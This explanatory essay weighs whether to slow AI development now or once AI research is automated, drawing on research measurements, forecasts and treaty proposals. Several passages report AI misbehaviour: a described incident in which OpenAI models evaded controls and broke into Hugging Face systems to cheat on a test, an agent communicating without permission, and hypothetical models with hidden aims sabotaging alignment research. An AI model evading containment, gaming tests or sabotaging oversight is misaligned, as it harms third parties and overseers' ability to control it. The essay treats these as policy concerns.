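# When to slow AI development: now, or once AI research is automated

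## What is the choice, and how far has AI research been automated?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Since late 2022, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, senior figures at some of these companies have called for slower development. Their main worry is that nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems far more capable than people. They disagree about when to slow down, and much of the disagreement is about AI research automation, which is the use of AI systems to design, build and test new ones. AI research is fully automated once this work no longer needs humans.

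Some people would save most of the slowdown for when AI systems take over AI research. They expect the danger to be concentrated in that period, when capabilities could improve faster than anyone can check them, and they expect the models of that time to be good enough to help with safety work. They also think the total delay available is limited, because competitors catch up and governments lose patience, so slowing down early would leave less time to slow down later.

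The other camp wants to slow or stop AI development now. Its members think waiting risks losing the chance to slow down at all, because they doubt that anyone will recognise the right moment, or act on it once AI is doing the research and the companies have more money and momentum. Some also think that safety research, law and international agreements need years of work before automation arrives.

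People who argue about slowing AI development often don't separate the questions of whether to do it, by how much, and when. Two people who both want twelve months of delay in total agree on the first two questions, but one may want to use the months now and the other may want to save them for later. Someone who wants a ten-year halt has less reason to care which month it begins. The common objection that a rival country would overtake applies to any long slowdown, early or late. A country's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next country, and it can give up that time to go slower. The objection affects when to slow down only if that lead is likely to grow or shrink in the meantime.

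A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. A pause, the extreme case, halts the development of more capable frontier models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In 2026 people began using "pacing" to mean limiting the rate of capability gains without halting them. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

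One possible way to pace AI development is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. A company can also make an if-then commitment, a promise to take stated precautions or stop if a stated capability appears. A responsible scaling policy is a company's written set of such promises. Critics of early pauses often point to hardware overhang, the computing power that accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when development resumes.

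The debate over when to slow AI development grew out of an earlier one over whether to discuss slowing it at all. In December 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay on why people who feared an AI catastrophe seldom considered slowing development. Grace thought many of them had dismissed the idea too quickly as hopeless or hostile to the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading laboratories kept training. That September the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a debate on an AI pause. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate distinguished a simple pause, which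 would start immediately, from a "surgical" pause, timed for when delay would do the most good. The current dispute is largely about whether a surgical pause is possible.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Capabilities improve partly because developers train models on more and better chips. They also improve through software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and methods with the stock of chips held fixed. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, defines this as the factor by which a team would have had to scale up its computing power to match a later model with an earlier model's algorithms. If the later model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute rose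 fourfold.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which ranges from help with code to a loop that runs without people. The loop doesn't need new chips, because a more efficient model lets a company run more copies, or the same number of smarter ones, on the machines it already has. Those copies do research that produces better software, which then does more research. If each round is faster than the last, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing the research.

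The rounds get faster only if better software adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, compares the two using a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all the research done so far, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the reasoning in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

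Suppose that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. Each further doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the AI researchers also work twice as fast as before, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the previous doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take the following times.

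| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, it improves at a steady exponential rate. Above 1, each doubling takes less time, and at r = 2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. The formula must fail at some point because algorithms can only become so efficient, and r should fall as they near that limit. In a second Forethought paper from 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as their central guess for r, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Because that range includes values below and above 1, the models don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

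Computing power for experiments is probably the limit that researchers discuss most. Testing an idea for a better algorithm requires training a model with it, so ten times as many ideas may only make a longer queue for the same chips. Training also takes time. A large run lasts weeks or months, and the next generation of automated researchers isn't available until it ends. Data can run short too, especially for tasks whose results no program can grade. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding soon stops helping if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. If that other work takes half of a team's time and can't be sped up, even instant coding at most doubles what the team produces. Colleagues at METR dispute how Kwa models this.

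### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on the loop so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team wanted to know whether capabilities inside the company were growing faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI.

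The public evidence for this answer is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look steeper than it was. Most of METR's team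 still settled on "about twice", partly because of evidence which Anthropic did not let METR publish, though neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised them.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. Its staff subjectively estimated that AI accounts for roughly 80% of it, and thought that other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, and Anthropic's own employees disagree about AI's share. Accelerations can also have other causes. Epoch AI found an earlier one that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline already includes most of that period, which makes it harder to attribute the newer rise to reasoning models.

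The assessment covers one company and "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. It may not hold for messier work, such as choosing which question to study. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so readers have to take it largely on trust. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

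A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in the research itself. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old growth and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra puts the current speed-up in labour at roughly ten times.

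In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate, saying the best internal model makes their own work about twelve times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the match with Cotra's figure proves little. Much depends on the assumption that labour and computing power count equally. If labour gets two thirds of the weight, speeding up algorithmic progress two to three times takes only about three to five times the labour. Under either weighting, researchers' work changes far more than the pace of progress does, so the pace alone understates how much AI has taken over.

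### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, instead estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, complete tasks from researchers without human intervention. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

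The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Use has grown along with success rates. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

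These success rates are limited evidence of the speed of research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may simply have learned which tasks to hand over. Running time measures activity, regardless of the quality of the result. The staff OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, AI has begun to supply ideas as well as labour, which a count of finished tasks would not show.

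### Automation by degrees

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, helps show how gradual the change is. It rates the company's research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human at all. At AL4 the AI leads, doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. The exact shares should be treated with care because the ratings came partly from Claude itself.

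Forecasters who extend such curves get dates that are near but uncertain. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts have a poor recent record. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

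People who promise to slow down "once AI research is automated" may therefore have quite different dates in mind. Those who mean AI that measurably speeds up the work could say this happened during 2026. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Research without humans is a later stage, which none of the work Anthropic measured had reached by August. AI does a growing share of the research between these two stages, and how long that period will last is unknown.

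## Why wait until AI research is automated before slowing down?

People who want to save most of the slowdown for when AI research is automated think a month of delay will be more useful then than now. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He didn't sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, because he thought the main question was what would happen during it. He expects far faster progress once AI can automate its own improvement. By then, AI systems might be able to hack the servers they run on and undermine the safety measures around them. Having six months rather than two to deal with that could make an enormous difference. He also expects much more political support for slowing down once there is clear evidence of such dangers.

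Automating AI research could speed up technology much more than people and institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and a co-author, imagines the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If AI causes a similar speedup, extra months will help most while it is underway.

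### Better models to study

The value of delay also depends on what researchers can learn during it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

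Amodei wants pacing to start now, although people still do part of the research, so his reason for not slowing down in 2023 is now a reason not to wait for full automation. That reasoning doesn't set a date by itself, because next year's models will nearly always teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei changed his mind because of the acceleration since the summer of 2026 and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. His argument about 2023 also covers only alignment research. Governments could have used extra time that year to write laws and design inspections, which don't require a capable model.

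Safety research done earlier can also protect more models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later model less dangerous. Research may become more productive as models improve, but waiting for that leaves the models built in the meantime with less protection. Gan compares pauses only within the period after AI has automated software engineering, so the paper's results don't show whether it would be better to pause before then. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety now, or how much it would once AI research is automated.

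AI could also do much of the safety research. Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, and that a slowdown should mainly provide time for automated alignment research. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He adds that the AI doing this work must be safe enough to use. A model with hidden aims could sabotage the research meant to control it, and its overseers might have only a few months to notice.

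A late pause also means living for longer with more dangerous models. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI gives more people the relevant skills, and that defences may not keep up. He sees this as a reason to pause earlier, if there is going to be a pause.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for a late pause by weighing the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, against the about 170,000 ordinary deaths that occur each day. If superintelligence would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 but has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it immediately lengthens expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This holds for any x below about 97%. Waiting makes sense only while safety work reduces x quickly enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime.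 For many of the values Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly to roughly human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations too, which supports a longer delay. He assumes that 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.1%. Another year's delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. His estimate doesn't show when the pause should begin.

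### Nobody can spend a lead twice

A developer that is ahead can slow down on its own until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Once they catch up, any further slowdown puts it behind. Shulman worries that a voluntary pause now would use up the chance of a more valuable one later.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a six-month lead, and AI will take over its research in two years. The year after that will bring as much progress as four years at the normal pace. Four years is the middle of MacAskill's best guess in 2025, which was that full automation would bring three to five years of progress in one year. The developer can ignore its lead, stop for six months now, or use the six months to lengthen the fast period.

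| Choice | AI takes over research | Length of fast period | Average pace in fast period | End of fast period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | Month 24 | 12 months | 4 times normal | Month 36 |
| Stop for six months now | Month 30 | 12 months | 4 times normal | Month 42 |
| Stretch the fast period | Month 24 | 18 months | 2.7 times normal | Month 42 |

Stopping now and stretching the fast period both delay the final model by six months. If the developer stops now, researchers get six more months with today's models, but in the fast period they have only about eight days for each month's worth of normal progress. Stretching the fast period raises that to about eleven days. The gain is modest, and the developer would need a three-year lead to slow the average rate of progress in that period to the normal pace.

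A six-month lead helps less in a bigger intelligence explosion. If three years of progress would otherwise happen in twelve months, using the lead to spread it over eighteen months slows it to twice the normal pace. Ten years of progress spread over the same eighteen months would still be 6.7 times the normal pace.

The size of the lead is uncertain too. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. With four years of progress due, a four-month lead would bring the average pace down to 3 times normal, and an eight-month lead to 2.4 times. The group also thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Gan explains that catching up could take longer than the lead itself because the rival makes much of its progress by learning from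 the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. But Gan fitted the paper's model to the group's one-year figure, so the model doesn't confirm it. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

The example assumes that the lead lasts, that the developer recognises when AI takes over, and that six months is enough to matter. The lead may well not last, because in two years a rival could steal the model, buy more chips or find a better training method. If only two months of the lead remain by month 24, the developer can reduce the pace only to 3.4 times normal. It has then traded six months of delay now for two months later, which helps only if a late month is worth more than three times an early one. That could be true if AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, because researchers would then do four months of today's work in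 each late month. If safety research speeds up less than threefold, the developer may have done better to stop at once.

The argument about using up a lead applies mainly to a developer or country that slows down alone. An agreement could in principle stop everyone at once and preserve every lead. Carlsmith doubts that it would preserve them fully, because a country that is behind could use the time to catch up, and inspectors might need to see the leader's methods before approving its next model.

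Shulman also thinks political capital is limited. An early pause would greatly annoy people who aren't worried about AI, while giving those who are worried only a small gain in safety. He would rather ask governments for more alignment research and closer supervision of the companies. But a small slowdown that went well could make governments more willing to try a larger one, so political support may not get used up the way a lead does.

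### Hardware overhang and laggards

A developer can keep acquiring chips while it pauses training. In Gan's models, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer would have four times as much after a one-year pause. Research speed in these models rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. If the developer resumed research with its usual share of chips, it would therefore advance twice as fast as before the pause and lose some of the time it had gained.

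A developer doesn't have to use the extra chips this way. Gan calculates that after a one-year pause, a developer could use an eighth of its computing power to make the same progress that would have taken half without the pause. It could use the rest for safety research or for customers. The overhang causes a jump only if the developer chooses to make one, or if competition leaves it little choice.

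Gan also assumes that chip supply grows at the same rate whatever happens. Companies buy chips partly because they expect to train better models, so a long pause might reduce their orders. A broader agreement could limit chips directly. Shulman criticized the 2023 letter partly because it would have stopped large training runs while leaving countries free to build up their chip industries and server farms.

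Chips also accumulate during a late pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause after AI has automated software engineering. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level, but after two years of chip growth it would need less than six. Hardware overhang is therefore a reason to keep any pause short, or to slow down without stopping, but it doesn't favour a late pause over an early one of the same length.

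One argument for waiting is that laggards could gain if only the leaders paused. Shulman says that if only the companies most worried about extinction had paused in 2023, the least worried would have gained influence. MacAskill has similarly argued that stopping the frontrunners could leave more companies in the race if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

In the EA Forum's 2023 debate, a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that this reasoning assumes international arms control is impossible. The commenter wanted immediate limits on larger models as a first step towards a global moratorium, not a pause in only a few places. Shulman accepts part of this objection, saying he might view a binding agreement differently if all the great powers supported it.

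Even then, developers outside the agreement could catch up through better software. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow this progress, since fewer people and chips would be working on it, but notes that automated research could speed it up. If automation tripled the rate, the same project would catch up in about nine months. Developers with their own automated researchers could therefore undermine a late pause much faster than an early one.

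### The case for going faster now

In a 2025 exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global halt, MacAskill said he thought going slightly faster for the time being was mildly good, though he was largely undecided and prone to changing his mind. Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already listed several reasons people gave for thinking that fast progress is safer, including that speeding up now might force later progress to be slower.

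MacAskill's main reason for waiting is that an earlier intelligence explosion would have fewer chips to run on. Computing power would limit it sooner, so it would be more gradual and software alone wouldn't take it as far. Under Gan's assumptions, an explosion that began a year earlier would start with a quarter of the computing power and run half as fast at first. MacAskill also prefers progress that depends on building more hardware, because it is slower and easier to control than progress in software.

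This works only if AI improves faster without companies getting more chips. But impressive models help companies raise money for data centres. If the supply of chips grew along with capabilities, the intelligence explosion would come sooner and be just as fast.

MacAskill also expects faster progress to alert society to the danger earlier, leaving more time to invest in aligning more powerful systems. But if the dangerous systems arrive earlier by the same amount, society gets no extra time between the warning and the danger. It also has less time for slow work such as reforming institutions, which he and his co-author say must begin before the explosion.

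His view of the risk depends partly on how large he expects the explosion to be. His best guess is that it would fit three to five years of progress into one, but he gives a 10% to 20% probability to a much larger explosion. He also thinks that how the explosion happens and how people govern it matter much more than when it happens, and he supports measures to slow the explosion itself. People who want to slow down now can accept all of this and still object that nobody is ready to govern the explosion yet, and that a delay would give people time to prepare.

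### Who would do the slowing?

Shulman would prefer an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research. His second choice is a race between large international blocs, with the leader far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. He considers a very close race between companies the worst case. Davidson (2025) proposes in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that companies pause when AI has doubled their pace of software progress, unless strong protections are in place, but he doesn't argue against slowing sooner.

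A leader that slows down alone could make the world less safe even if it makes its own models safer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds this for two rules, a cap on monthly risk and a waiting period for new models. Both lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but they slow the leader most near the end of the fast period. The rival can then catch up, with models that are very capable but less safe than the leader's, and the total risk rises. The result comes from an illustrative model with assumed risks, so it shows only that this could happen.

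Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to secure the lead first. In a 2024 passage that Carlsmith quotes, the US offers China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the US "will decisively win". They would get a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference, and would join a system of safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. The plan requires the US to go fast before it can slow down, which gives China a reason to speed up too, and to attack the American project before China loses the race. Carlsmith's main worry about such plans is that they rely on one country or coalition becoming militarily dominant.

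*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on deterrence instead. Carlsmith describes the hope as being that countries will hold back dangerous projects because rivals threaten to sabotage them, or carry out the threat. Deterrence wouldn't require the leader to give up its lead voluntarily, and it could grow out of existing rivalries without a treaty. Carlsmith thinks it looks dangerously unstable, since it would fail if a country learned to defend its project against sabotage. The timing would also depend on when a rival felt threatened enough to act, which may not be when safety researchers most need the time.

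Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the US and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. They would have six years to prepare for the pause, but would then have to maintain it for five. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep cooperating for about 19 months, after which growing computing power makes cheating too hard to deter. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still only a little over half the planned pause.

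## Why slow or stop AI development now?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts the pause in 2035, but as of December 2026 the group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks American companies should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, and even then should go as slowly as they can without losing.

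This is a much earlier stop than the one in AI 2027, the scenario the group published in April 2025. In its slowdown ending, a fictional American company has already automated its research when its staff find signs that the newest model is misaligned. They stop using it for research and go back to a more transparent model, while the government gives the company its rivals' computing power to protect the US lead. The slowdown lasts only months, and the company still builds superintelligence in 2028. The group said at the time that it didn't endorse many of the choices in that ending.

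People who want to stop AI development now give four main reasons. They say that nobody can tell how close the dangerous point is, that treaties and inspections take years to set up, that events will move too fast for governments to respond once AI does the research, and that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

### What the campaigners want

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has the most detailed plan. Its leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), also from MIRI, contains a draft treaty.

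Under the draft, the US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (total calculations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into more capable general AI, and could go beyond sanctions to disrupt a rogue project. People could keep using existing models and building narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades, until alignment researchers had years of success and experts agreed that their methods worked.

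PauseAI, a network of campaign groups, also wants a treaty. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) describes plans for a march on 14 November from the US embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. About 90 people rallied in Berlin at the start of that month. According to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), they wanted Germany to open negotiations with other EU countries and partners such as the UK. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that governments act at once to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, partly by banning AI systems that improve other AI systems.

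The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised, is less specific. Its tens of thousands of signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They don't ask for a halt to work on earlier models, so someone who wants to continue until AI can automate research could also sign it.

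| Group | Demand | Reasons that matter most to it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A treaty halting frontier training and research | All four |
| PauseAI | Treaty negotiations now | Treaties take years, and nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe |
| ControlAI | No superintelligence for 20 years | Institutions take years to build, and AI-run research could escape control |
| Signatories of the 2025 Statement | No superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support | Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe |
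| AI Futures Project | A pause as soon as possible, then talks with China | Safety needs more years than the US lead can provide |

### Nobody knows how close the danger is

Scher and colleagues point out that researchers can't reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. They would rather set limits on training too low than discover afterwards that a training run went too far. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks experts won't settle their basic disagreements about the danger in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision, and wants a pause now.

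An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 made several people more inclined to support slowing or stopping AI development now. During internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they did so to cheat on a test.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one team had seen an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was. The break-in followed within days, and the company's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some training runs and said it would pace capability development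 when safety required it.

In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a full pause. He wrote that AI had reached the critical threshold at which the companies had promised to stop. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August post on Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces the letter.

The incident shows that a company can overlook a warning for weeks, even when the model runs on its own servers, but it doesn't show that the automation of AI research will go unnoticed. METR measured the speedup at Anthropic while people still did much of the work. Waiting to slow down until AI research is automated would require that kind of measurement.

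Uncertainty can also lead people to stop too early. If companies had halted at GPT-4 in 2023, the world would have missed more than three years of useful models. Not knowing where the danger lies favours a halt only if stopping too early does much less harm than stopping too late. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it obviously does, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" by comparison. People who expect a smaller risk from AI, or larger benefits, have less reason to agree.

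### Treaties and inspections take years

If governments began work on a treaty only once AI research was automated, they would start without inspectors or a list of the world's chips. Under MIRI's plan, intelligence services would have to find the existing chips, and inspectors would need physical access to them because the tools for checking chips remotely are still at an early stage. If governments waited, there would also be more chips to find and perhaps secret state facilities.

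Better algorithms make inspection harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years. The draft treaty requires no approval below that level. If automation tripled the speed of this decline, the model would reach the threshold in about 17 months. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

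Stopping before automation also makes the treaty simpler. Once a company has a model that can do AI research, banning new training runs isn't enough, because the company can run many copies of the model it already has. Governments would then have to control how companies use their models, which requires more invasive inspections.

These are good reasons to start preparing now, but governments could register chips and train inspectors while companies kept developing AI. MIRI itself proposes to build up to the full treaty in stages. Carlsmith calls creating the option to slow down "building the brakes", and thinks the case for it is much clearer than the case for any particular international halt. The 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter also asks for the ability to slow down later. The need for preparation justifies a halt now only if companies would otherwise automate AI research before governments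 are ready.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) takes METR's findings at Anthropic as evidence that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down. Given that timeline, Jurkovic wants a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. A treaty would probably come too late for that even if talks began today, so Jurkovic recommends lobbying the companies and the state of California instead.

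### Could governments still act later?

How far AI would get ahead of governments depends on the size of the intelligence explosion. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expects a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least once a day when AI runs the whole research process. Such jumps now take three to six months, so progress would be roughly 90 to 180 times faster, and no parliament could pass a law between two such jumps. But at four times the normal pace, the middle of MacAskill's best guess, a law that took six months to pass would arrive after two years' worth of progress, when it might be out of date but could still help.

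Countries and companies may also come to depend on AI too much to stop it. An army that plans with AI, or a company whose staff no longer understand its code, would lose more from a halt in 2028 than from one in 2026. AI companies would also have more money to spend on resisting a halt. MIRI's treaty would avoid part of this problem because it leaves existing models running, but a country that expected to need better models for its defence would still object.

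So far, political support for a slowdown has grown along with the models' capabilities, as Shulman predicted. Company heads asked for a slower pace in September 2026. That month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law. According to Common Dreams, it would pause AI development until guardrails are in place and ban superintelligence completely. This support has not yet led to a halt. Weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still planned to release the company's next model, Astra, soon.

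### How long will safety take?

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take much longer than a few months of work with automated researchers. If a few months were enough, a company with a modest lead could wait until AI research is automated and use its lead to slow down then. The AI Futures Project doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. It therefore wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than the US lead over China allows. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

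The main argument against slowing now is that AI will do the safety research quickly. Scher and colleagues answer that the first automated researchers may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to create. They share Carlsmith's worry about models with hidden aims, and doubt that anyone could be confident of avoiding such models or getting useful work from them.

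Relying on automated safety research is risky, but a long halt could fail too. In Gan's main example, both countries had reason to keep a pause going for only about 19 months. Choosing between the two plans requires comparing the chance that automated safety research fails with the chance that the halt collapses.

Even if many years are needed, starting a halt earlier is better only if waiting would make it harder to agree on or enforce, or if companies would build something dangerous in the meantime.

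### Should one company stop alone?

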